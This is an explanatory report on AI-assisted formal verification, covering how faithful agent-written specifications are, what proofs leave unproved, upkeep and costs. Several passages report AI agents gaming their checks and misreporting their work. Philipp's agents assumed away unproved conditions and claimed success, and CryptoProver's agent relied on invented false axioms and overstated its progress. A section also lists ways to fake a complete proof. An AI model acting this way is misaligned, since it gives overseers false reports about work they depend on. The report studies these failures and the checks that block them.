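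In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 to write only a specification and a program that meets it. Three auditing agents, which could run the verifier and the real code, examined each specification. The pass rate was 46.0% for Nagini, 60.0% for Velvet and 61.4% for Lean, an average of 56%.

The most common fault, found in 42.5% of the specifications, was covering only part of the behaviour the issue required. Ma and colleagues use the word "faithful" only for coverage of this required behaviour. About 13% of the specifications ruled out correct behaviour, and each of the other faults was rare. The agents usually described the functions they covered well enough, but often left other required behaviour unspecified. This also happened with fixes that involve a single function, since Ma and colleagues' own specifications needed more than one function for only 158 of the 500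 issues.

The results were worse on larger changes. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on 242 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes nine functions and 146 lines. Opus 4.8 resolved 61.2% of the tasks with no help, but only about 50% when it had to write its own specification. It resolved 55.8% to 59.9% when given a correct formal specification, and 73.1% when given a correct English one. They suggest that a formal specification of the core behaviour draws the agent's attention away from the rest of the edit. When patches with counterexamples no longer counted as resolved, the unaided rate fell from 61.2% to 17.4%, so most of the patches that passed the tests had a detectable flaw.

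### Do bad specifications cause bad patches?

On the original 500 issues, Ma and colleagues also audited the specifications that agents had written alongside their patches. The audit failed 92.3% of the specifications when the patch did not resolve the issue, and 50.5% when it did. The auditors saw neither the patch nor its test results, so knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced them.

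The difference is large, but it doesn't show that the bad specifications caused the bad patches. A vague or difficult issue, or a misreading by the agent, would make both worse. Most agents also started editing the repository before they had verified anything, so an agent with a wrong patch might have written a specification to fit it.

Supplying a correct specification is closer to a causal test, because the researchers changed the specification and the resolution rate rose. But this also gave the agent new information about the task. The English specification is a rough control for that, since it supplied similar information without a formal proof. It raised the resolution rate at least as much, which suggests that agents gain more from knowing the requirements than from having a verifier check that the code meets them.

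The audit could still help predict whether a patch will pass the hidden tests. With about 85% of issues resolved, these rates imply that a patch has about a 97% chance of passing if its specification passes the audit, and about a 75% chance if it fails. A failed audit is therefore weak evidence that a patch will fail the hidden tests. Those tests miss many faults, though, and some of the "resolved" patches with bad specifications were probably wrong too.

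### Remedies and what has been tested

The most direct way to stop a model from weakening its specification is to freeze it. Qian and colleagues did this but did not run the same loop with an editable specification, so it is unclear how much weakening they prevented. Freezing also removes one of the loop's hoped-for benefits, because a failed proof can no longer lead to a better specification. One compromise would be to allow changes only after an agent proves that no program can meet the specification. Gloeckle and colleagues' agents were good at finding such proofs, but none of these studies used the proofs to decide when a specification may change.

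VCG has different agents write the specification and the proof, but Vempaty and colleagues did not compare this with a single agent doing both. All of VCG's agents use Claude Opus 4.7, so they may well misread a request in the same way. Vempaty and colleagues report that, in an early version of VCG, the check that components were tied to the specification rejected about 27% of those Dafny had accepted, but they say that confirming this figure would require the original records.

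Ma and colleagues' blind auditors are more independent, because they have different information and their job is to break the specification. A reviewer's tools also seem to matter. According to an appendix, the judges who compared each patch with the verified code were also supposed to check that self-written specifications matched the issue, and they rejected very few. The auditors, who could run programs against the specifications, later rejected about half of the self-written ones from resolved issues. But when building the benchmark, Ma and colleagues could check everything against a known fix, which a developer with a new request does not have.

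None of these studies tested human approval of the model's specifications. The results with correct specifications suggest that approval could help resolve roughly ten percentage points more issues on small fixes and no more on larger ones. A person without access to the hidden tests would probably achieve less. Approval might still be worthwhile because only proofs against faithful specifications reduce the unproven share.

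Vempaty and colleagues make the simplest proposal, which is to report some measure of the specification alongside the acceptance rate. Acceptance rates alone can exaggerate the difference between two models. In VeriGen-C, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 124 of the 164 HumanEval-X tasks and GPT-5.4 verified 95, but their scores fell to 77 and 73 after the specification check. Wang and Sun used the check only as a final filter and did not send rejected specifications back for repair. Sending them back might improve them, but the model might then revise them only to satisfy the checker, which had already accepted four specifications that contradicted the request.

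## What does a proof leave unproved?

Even with a faithful specification and a proof accepted by a verifier, the largest-element function can return a wrong answer if the compiler mistranslates it or a memory chip fails. In a larger program, the result may be right but come too late, or the running time may reveal a password. A stronger prover would not prevent these failures, because a proof covers only its own statement and holds only under its assumptions. Provers themselves are also limited, though less than people often think.

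### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes, rather than how it is written, has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Meeting the specification for the largest element is such a property.

The theorem follows from a result by Alan Turing, who had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program ever stops. Suppose someone had a procedure that decides whether any given program always stops and returns the largest element of a list `a`. To find out whether some program P stops on an input x, they could apply the procedure to this program:

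```
run P on x
return the largest element of a
```

If P stops on x, the new program is correct. If P runs forever, the new program never returns anything, so it is incorrect. The procedure would therefore settle whether P stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible in general. (For Hoare's weaker kind of correctness, which ignores runs that never end, the same argument works if the second line returns a wrong answer.)

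Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that takes any program, always finishes and is always right about whether the program is correct. Verifiers such as Dafny don't attempt this. Dafny may reject a correct program or run out of time, but it is still useful if it never accepts an incorrect one. Developers also don't have to prove arbitrary programs correct. A person or a model can choose a loop with a simple invariant and supply the invariant with the code. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, and the theorem doesn't limit it.

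Under any fixed set of sound axioms, some programs can be neither proved correct nor proved incorrect. Otherwise, a computer could decide whether any program is correct by trying all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that settled the question, and Rice's theorem rules this out. But the provers' failures on Vero and AEGIS have more ordinary explanations, such as a missing invariant or a short time limit.

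### The assumptions behind a proof

A Lean proof depends first on the kernel. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and these are unlikely to all share the same bug. Users can export a proof and check it with a different kernel, as Lean's chief architect explains in *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel does not check whether the axioms are true. Most mathematicians accept Lean's three standard axioms, but a user can add more. An axiom that contradicts the others makes it possible to prove anything, including that the faulty largest-element program is correct. Users of Dafny and Verus must trust more code, because they rely on the solver and on the software that turns programs into formulas.

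The next thing left unproved is the compiler. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote almost entirely, in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 verification conditions. Those conditions are about the source code, but the computer runs machine code from an ordinary compiler, and a compiler bug could break a program whose source is correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic recently found bugs in two widely trusted tools, the Rust compiler and the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the operating system runs them.

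One remedy is to verify the compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. Another is to prove theorems directly about the compiled program. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does this for xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Claude agents helped write the roughly 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The theorems are about the exact file that the compiler produced, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

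Anyone relying on the proof still has to trust a model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used an existing formal model of RISC-V processors and added their own models of shared memory, the disk and other devices. During the proof, they found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the processor model and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean. The theorem also assumes a limit on how far the processor reorders memory reads and writes, so it does not apply to a chip that reorders them more freely.

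The statement being proved can also include assumptions. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, and concern whether the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An image decoder could meet that condition and still return the wrong picture. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* adds that the proofs apply only to single-threaded programs in a modelled Linux environment.

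Most programs also call libraries that nobody has verified. Philipp's software gets its random numbers from Linux and sends data through network sockets, both outside SPARK. GNATprove checks that the verified code respects each component's stated contract, but it does not examine the component itself. If the contract is wrong, a valid proof can have a false conclusion.

A dispute about libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, shows how this can happen inside a verified project. Cryspen wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. In reply, the consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) claimed to have found two errors in the library's mathematical specification of an encryption scheme, and one in a correctness proof that the documentation called complete. It also reports that a wrong specification of multiplication makes some of the library's proofs for fast processor instructions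 unsound. The two companies are on bad terms, so these claims deserve an independent check.

### From Rust to Lean

Proving Rust code in Lean adds one more assumption, that the Lean program behaves like the Rust one. Ganguly and colleagues translate the code with Charon, which converts the Rust program into a simpler intermediate form, and Aeneas, which turns that form into Lean functions.

The largest-element program changes m and i on each pass of its loop, but a Lean function cannot change a variable. Aeneas therefore generates a function for a single pass, which takes the current m and i and returns either "continue" with their new values or "done" with the result. A second function calls the first until it returns "done". As in Rust-Prover, an overflow or a read outside the list produces an error, which the proof has to rule out.

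When Rust code accesses a list element to change it, the Lean version gets the element's current value and a function that builds a new list with a different value in that place. The proof must then also establish facts that a Rust programmer takes for granted, such as that the list keeps its length.

This method relies on Rust's ownership rules, which normally stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. Without them, a change in one place could affect a value elsewhere, and a simple function could not describe it. Ganguly and colleagues' pipeline cannot handle such unrestricted sharing. It also excludes hash tables, nested references, closures (functions that carry variables with them) and programs that keep state between calls.

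*Unsafe Rust*, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks, is a more serious gap. It accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to slides from Lean (2026). The slides describe Anneal, a tool from a Google team that lets developers write Lean specifications in Rust comments. An agent has used Anneal to write some unsafe code and prove it sound. But if Anneal cannot analyze an unsafe operation, the developer states what the operation does as an axiom, and the proof depends on that axiom being true.

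To test the translation in AEGIS, Ganguly and colleagues ran the Rust and Lean versions of each program on the same inputs. They discarded 311 programs, which could have failed because of a mistranslation, an unsupported feature or wrong answers in Rust. Lean evaluates programs slowly, so they limited the size of the integers and lists, and the comparison could miss an error that appears only near the largest machine integer. The Lean proof covers every permitted input, but the evidence that it applies to the Rust program comes from a finite set of tests.

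The same problem arises when people write both versions by hand. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic, produces a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply. It includes a slow checker written in Lean, which is proved to accept only what it should, and a fast C++ checker for daily use. The two agreed on every test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the team still does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and that someone has to compare them by reading the Lean statements.

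### Proof files that only look complete

An agent can report a false success without getting the kernel to accept an invalid proof. It can leave a placeholder where the proof should be, add the missing claim as an axiom, or replace the theorem with an easier one. It can also leave the theorem unchanged but change a definition that the theorem uses. For example, if it redefines "sorted" to be true of every list, it can prove that any program that returns a list returns a sorted one.

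Philipp's agents did similar things unprompted. When one could not prove some conditions for an encryption scheme, it used a command that makes GNATprove assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this use of the command, the agent began excluding code from verification in many places instead. Automatically banning such exclusions was impractical because network code legitimately has to be excluded, so Philipp relies on written instructions and human review.

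In Lean, automatic checks can block most of these shortcuts. Ganguly and colleagues freeze the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so an agent cannot change the statement or the definitions above it. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, including those used through other lemmas, and the list also shows placeholders. Their system rejects any proof that uses an axiom not on an approved list. A separate program makes this final check with a read-only copy of Lean, so an agent cannot influence the result by tampering with the tools it used during the search.

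Anyone with the same files can repeat the check, so no one has to trust the agent or the company that ran it. But none of this helps if the frozen statement was already too weak. Only the checks on specifications described earlier can expose that fault.

### Requirements outside the specification

Some requirements are hard to write as a formula. Philipp's collection includes a messaging program with windows and forms, and GNATprove showed that an input form is free of run-time errors. But Philipp knows of no formula for whether people find the interface smooth or pleasant to look at. A program could meet a requirement that every button respond within a tenth of a second and still confuse its users. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* makes a similar point about social media services, where "correct" has a much less definite meaning than in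 mathematics. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers also can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

Other requirements have a precise meaning but lie outside a *functional* specification, which only relates outputs to inputs. Timing is the most important of these for security. Suppose a program compares an entered password with the stored password character by character and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer for each correct character at the start, so an attacker who measures the time can work out the password one character at a time.

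Philipp used two tools to test whether running time depended on secret data, and the agents' code had to pass both tests before it counted as finished. Passing is evidence that the code doesn't leak secrets through its running time, but it doesn't prove this, because a leak may occur in a situation the tools did not try. Philipp suggests adding a machine-checked proof in the future, so this gap may be temporary.

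The xv6 theorem has gaps of this kind too. It states that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system may output only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. A system that never printed anything would satisfy this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 shows that it does respond, but they have not proved that it always will. They also haven't proved that one process's data cannot leak to another. Both properties can be stated formally, so further proofs could close these gaps, unlike the one about pleasant interfaces.

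### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. Suppose somebody rewrites the largest-element loop to start at the end of the list. The program is still correct and the specification is the same, but the old invariant describes the first i elements, which the new loop visits last. The verifier will reject the program until someone supplies a new invariant.

A proof can also break when nobody has touched the code. An SMT solver uses rules of thumb to decide what to try first, and a new version may fail to find a proof that the old one found. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes some memory-copying routines he had proved in SPARK seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the latest prover could no longer verify it. He expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. An AI agent fixed the proof in about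 an hour, using the code, his original blog post about it and a few hints from him. In a second round, it adjusted the proof to work within a time limit of 120 seconds instead of 600.

Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the prover, so he has an interest in telling this story. The code already contained much of the reasoning as assertions, which probably made the repair easier. A single success is also not enough to estimate how often agents fail.

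The Lean slides describe a harder project, in which Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the Move programming language in 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, which would hardly have been practical by hand. In all these reports, people describe their own projects, with no comparison group. A controlled study could give agents and engineers the same time limit to repair the same proofs, all broken by real updates.

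Maintaining the code also conflicts with freezing the specification. A new feature may require a new postcondition, and somebody has to decide whether an agent's edit to the specification reflects the new requirement or only makes the proof easier. This review takes time. According to Inc. Russia, Apple has to be cautious about updating a cryptographic library it verified because the audits take so long.

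### The sceptics' case

Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, objects that a proof does not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. He adds that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its tests then found more defects in the verified code. Inc. Russia reports this second-hand, without describing the defects. Wilson also has a commercial interest, since his company sells an alternative to formal verification, which it presented in a press release as the solution to checking AI-written code (Antithesis, 2026).

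Philipp has no such interest and reports the same experience in more detail. In one encryption scheme, an agent wrote a routine that was correct for the smallest key size but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove proved every condition, and only standard test cases for the larger sizes exposed the fault. In a program for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. GNATprove again proved every condition, and even the opening exchange with another program worked, but the first encrypted message failed.

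In both of these modules, however, GNATprove had shown only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow. Nobody had specified the correct output, so the tests found faults in behaviour that no one had tried to prove correct. Philipp did prove functional correctness for a few parts of the collection, such as the hash functions and AES encryption, and neither defect was in those parts. Wilson's defects may have been of the same kind, but it is impossible to tell without details.

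Testing misses faults too, as an example from Wilson's own company, Antithesis, shows. Hillel Wayne (2026) describes a program in which two threads each check whether a counter is zero and, if it is, add one. The counter should end at 1, but it can end at 2 if both threads check it before either one changes it. This never happened in 100,000 runs, and it happened 8 times in a further 6 million. Wayne also described the program to a model checker, a tool that explores every possible state of a simplified model. The tool missed the fault when the model treated checking and adding as a single step, which they are not in the real program, and found it immediately once Wayne split them.

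The company's staff use both methods. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes formal models of software that keeps copies of data in agreement, and discusses how one can know that the models match the real programs. Verification has also found faults that testing missed, such as the 11 bugs in xv6. Anthropic reports that its proofs of the 123 libraries uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

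June Andronick and Gerwin Klein worked on the original proof of seL4 and now run Proofcraft, a software verification company. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* contains a small example. A model-written specification defines an import as allowed if it is signed or if the policy permits unsigned imports. It also includes the claim that an unsigned import is not allowed when the policy forbids unsigned imports. This claim only repeats the definition, so proving it would show nothing about the software.

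Andronick and Klein worry about valid proofs of useless statements, which a proof checker would accept. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the optimists' usual reply that the checker will reject any nonsense a model writes. That is a good answer only to worries about invalid proofs.

Anthropic's bug tests give some idea of how much depends on the statement being proved. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5, writing informal correctness proofs, found 8 of 21 known bugs when it had to work out for itself which rules the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers told it which rule each bug violated. Part of the improvement must come from the hint, since the researchers picked each rule because they already knew the code violated it.

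Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their English documents. With such a specification, the swapped fields in the login program would have made the proof fail. This could work well for encryption and network protocols, where many programs implement the same standard. It would not help much with ordinary business software, which usually has no published standard to formalize.

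## What does proving cost, and what is the money buying?

Estimates of the cost of a proof by hand usually start from seL4, whose original proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. If an expert costs $100 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year (both assumptions), the proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts seL4's ratio at 23 lines of proof per line of code. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

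Estimates for automated proof are far lower. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project where agents produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of Lean proof. It estimates the average cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, though this varied a lot with the algorithm and the model. Philipp thinks the cost of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40 for his SPARK software.

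These figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 20 person-years are human labour, while the few dollars per line seem to be mostly fees for using the models. Philipp mainly proved the absence of run-time errors, which is easier than proving that the answers are right. Copying an existing proof is also easier than inventing one. *CompCert4Lean* describes parallel coding agents porting CompCert to Lean in six weeks, but the agents could follow definitions and theorems that took the original developers years to work out.

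### What the $500 Signal proof proved

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the elliptic-curve arithmetic that the encrypted messaging app Signal uses. The paper is the primary source for an Inc. Russia report that an AI tool verified the Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500, when a similar task had taken three specialists five months. The report overstates the result, because CryptoProver did not verify the protocol, which is the set of rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages.

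People supplied a lot before the timed run began. The code was already finished and could not be changed. They gave CryptoProver preconditions and postconditions for the library's public functions, along with a trusted collection of definitions, arithmetic facts and 48 axioms, and they chose which modules to verify and in what order. Claude Fable 5 then wrote the internal specifications and all the proofs needed to show that the code met its specifications. This took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees, and Verus accepted the whole library.

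At $100 an hour, three people working full time for five months would cost about $240,000, roughly 500 times as much. But Sun and colleagues point out that the two efforts are not directly comparable, because the five months are calendar time rather than hours worked, and the 11.4 hours leave out the preparation. They expect a large saving in human work but did not measure it.

The $467 also excludes the cost of learning how to run such a system. In an earlier campaign on the same library, the agent was given all the specifications and only had to write the proofs. It spent $1,452 and reported that 97.1% of the work was done. An audit then found that 11 proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false, and that another five proofs had broken other modules. The prompt had forbidden both, but no program enforced those rules. A third rule, against changing the specification,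 was checked automatically and held throughout. The same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45.

Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for each known way of cheating. A single run of Fable 5 on the main task, without these checks or the rest of CryptoProver, cost $1,117 and ended with a claim of success while seven errors remained. With only one such run, the difference in cost could partly be chance.

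The human share of the work is even clearer in the second example, an encryption library called chacha20. Proving it cost $4.14, which would pay for two and a half minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour, and people surely spent longer than that writing and checking the formal specification.

A proof about Signal's own protocol code followed in November 2026. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code produced it for a compiled version of libsignal, the library inside the app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean to reason about the protocol and 5.3 million to connect that reasoning to the machine code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the project took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also put two old bugs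 back into the code, and the system proved that each buggy version was insecure.

The agents marked one per cent of the codebase for people to check. If "codebase" means the Lean files, that is about 65,000 lines, which is a lot to read in a month. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and that DeepMind did not disclose its cost. We therefore have a price for the library but only a duration for the protocol.

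### Paying for one step at a time

Most of the provers described earlier try to prove as much as possible within a fixed budget. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, try to reduce the bill as well. Their system, CoCo-Prover, treats every step of a proof as a purchase and scores a run by

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{solved}] - \lambda C$$

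The first term is 1 if the proof is complete and 0 otherwise, C is the total amount spent, and λ is a small positive number. Success therefore matters most, and cost matters mainly when options are about equally likely to succeed. Because C covers the whole task, an expensive lemma can be worth proving if several goals use it.

Nobody can calculate exactly which step is best to spend money on next, so a language model called the router chooses, using written rules that it may revise as results come in. It can try a fixed set of Lean tactics without a model call, have an agent write a proof, request a helper lemma, or request a diagnosis of a failed attempt. If the diagnosis shows that a lemma was false, the system discards only the work that depended on it. The router also decides how much reasoning to pay for at each step.

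Yao and colleagues tested CoCo-Prover with three models on CLEVER, VERINA, ALGOVERI, Vero and 300 conditions from NTP4VC, with a limit of $30 per problem in the main tests. They compared costs only on problems that both systems solved, because a system that gives up early or cheats would otherwise look cheap. The strongest competitor was Humanize, an open-source prover built on ordinary coding agents. The table shows the total cost with GPT-5.6-Terra.

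| Benchmark (Yao and colleagues) | Problems both solved | Humanize | CoCo-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 157 | $136.60 | $94.40 |
| VERINA | 187 | $299.50 | $244.50 |
| ALGOVERI | 66 | $67.40 | $66.60 |

CoCo-Prover was about 19% cheaper over the 410 problems, a saving of 24 cents each. The choice of model made a bigger difference. CoCo-Prover solved all 189 VERINA tasks for $245 with GPT-5.6-Terra and for $80 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Humanize solved only 73.5% of them with DeepSeek, so the main benefit of careful orchestration may be that a cheap model becomes good enough. (All 189 can be proofs only if somebody had corrected the statements that Harmonic refuted.)

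In a smaller test on 30 problems, replacing the router with a fixed order of actions raised the cost by 40%. Removing helper lemmas raised it by 42% and left three problems unsolved.

CoCo-Prover completed up to 26 of Vero's 43 repositories, while the ordinary coding agents in the same study completed at most three. This gap probably exaggerates CoCo-Prover's advantage, because GPT-5.5 had completed 25 with an ordinary agent in the benchmark's own proof-only test. The models and budgets differed, so it isn't clear why the ordinary agents in the CoCo-Prover study did so much worse. Both systems solved at most three of the same repositories, so the study provides very little evidence about relative cost at repository scale, where a saving would matter most.

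### When checking costs more than proving

VeriContest shows what happens to the budget once proofs are cheap. Serbanuta and colleagues paid $1,792 for proofs covering all 1,007 specifications. Suppose a person had spent 15 minutes checking each specification, at $100 an hour. The time and the wage are both assumptions, but they give a review cost of

$$1{,}007 \times 0.25 \times \$100 \approx \$25{,}000$$

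This is 14 times the cost of proving and 39 times the $643 recorded for the later run that tried a cheap model first. The $643 excludes some sessions whose costs were not recorded.

The general result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. At $100 an hour, review costs more than proof once a reviewer spends more than 64 seconds on each specification. At $50 an hour, the threshold is about two minutes. CoCo-Prover's 19% saving would pay for only nine seconds of review per problem.

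Fifteen minutes may also be too short for a review. Human reviewers found 72 of the 132 specifications that Xie and colleagues had to correct. If 15-minute reviews had found the same 72, finding each faulty specification would have cost about $350. Negative tests exposed the other 60, so it makes sense to run such tests before paying for human review.

Serbanuta and colleagues avoided most of this cost by starting from expert-written specifications. They don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

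The same shift has occurred in the search for security flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May 2026. Only 75 of 530 serious bugs reported to maintainers had a patch when Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* appeared. People still have to check the specifications for proofs, even though they don't have to check the proofs themselves.

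*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on philanthropy, proposes spending money to train more experts and help each one secure more critical systems. If human review is the main cost, this is probably a better use of donations than making proof search cheaper, which companies are already funding.

### Who is paying, and for what

The sums below come from press reports by Inc. Russia and The Indian Express, not from the companies' accounts.

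| Company | Reported funding | Stated aim | Evidence on code so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom | $200 million round in March 2026, at a value of $1.6 billion | Verify code as its system proves mathematics | Reports high scores on a standard benchmark |
| Harmonic | $295 million in total | Verify software and chip designs with Aristotle | Its own VERINA run, with 160 proofs and 23 refutations |
| &Truth | $70 million | Automate verification for any programming language | CryptoProver, through two of the paper's authors |
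| Logical Intelligence | Not given | Verify software automatically | Claims 100% on VERINA, without a published method |

The three known sums add up to $565 million. That would pay for about 140 hand proofs the size of seL4's at the assumed price, covering 1.2 million lines of C in total, or more than 400 million proofs at VeriContest's average of $1.35. Investors presumably want something in between: proofs about large programs that nobody has yet specified. None of the companies' results in the table shows that a customer can get this today.

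The large laboratories have published more but disclosed less about cost. Metz lists Anthropic and OpenAI among those hoping to verify the world's software with Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof in pure mathematics that used about six billion output tokens in just under two weeks. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the output alone would cost about $150,000. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that DeepMind is releasing its Signal specification and proof so others can check them, but that its researcher Swarat Chaudhuri said there is "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all software.

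Public money also supports some of this work. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a contract from DARPA, the US defence research agency, so taxpayers helped fund the result that press reports now use to introduce &Truth. In Britain, the public agency ARIA funds research on mathematical guarantees for AI through its Safeguarded AI programme. Neither the acknowledgement nor the price of a single proof shows how much public money has gone into closing the gap for ordinary code.

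### What else the same money could buy

*Property-based testing* is the closest alternative to proof. A developer states a property, such as the two-part postcondition for the largest element, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. This requires much the same specification as a proof. Under the VeriContest assumptions, checking a specification costs $25 and proving the program adds $1.78, or about 7%. A developer therefore has little reason to stop at testing for a small function that the tools support. In a large repository, however, testing can start immediately, while a proof may never be finished.

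*Fuzzing* feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and usually looks for crashes, so it doesn't need a full specification, but it can miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications for Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries. One bug Claude found in an image decoder took about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger. Reusing fuzz tests avoids much of the cost of writing specifications, but mostly yields proofs that a program won't crash, not that its answers are right.

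Fuzzing can also find faults in code that a proof doesn't cover. In the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

Asking a model to review code may be better value when the aim is only to find bugs. In Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, described by Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the code without hints and 8 by writing informal proofs. AI-assisted fuzzing found none. The tests also found 316 other bugs, of which 189 were already fixed or known. But a review that finds no bugs doesn't show that the code has none. Finding a vulnerability worth acting on also still costs a few thousand dollars.

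*Memory-safe languages* such as Rust rule out many memory errors in ordinary code without anyone writing a specification, and the compiler repeats the check at every build. The main cost is rewriting old software. For a large C program with many memory errors, switching to such a language is probably a better first use of money than proof. Rewriting the faulty largest-element program in Rust would not correct its error.

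None of these studies gave each method the same budget on the same software, so they can't rank the methods by value for money. A simple calculation can still show when a proof is worth buying. If C is the full cost of the specification, review, proof and upkeep, L is the loss from a fault, and p is the chance that the proof prevents a fault the cheaper methods would miss, then the proof pays if

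$$p \times L > C$$

If proving a 1,000-line component costs $3 per line plus 80 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, the total is $11,000 before upkeep. When a fault would cost $1 million, the proof is worth the money if it has more than a 1.1% chance of preventing one. It wouldn't be worth it for a $10,000 fault, even if it were certain to prevent it.

Cryptographic libraries are good candidates by this test because they are small, change slowly and protect many users. A shop's website that changes every week is a much worse one. Attempting a proof can also be useful before any code exists. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by the blockchain company Category, describes modelling a planned rule for account balances in Rocq. Within a few weeks, the attempted proof exposed a flaw in the design, which could still be fixed by changing a document instead of code.

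*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying small, widely used codebases (fewer than 200,000 lines) as lower-risk when there is a concrete plan for adoption, though it still takes a lot of resources. Verifying browsers and operating systems would bring larger benefits but would be much harder. The essay also warns that nobody may adopt the verified code, which could make even a successful proof a poor investment.
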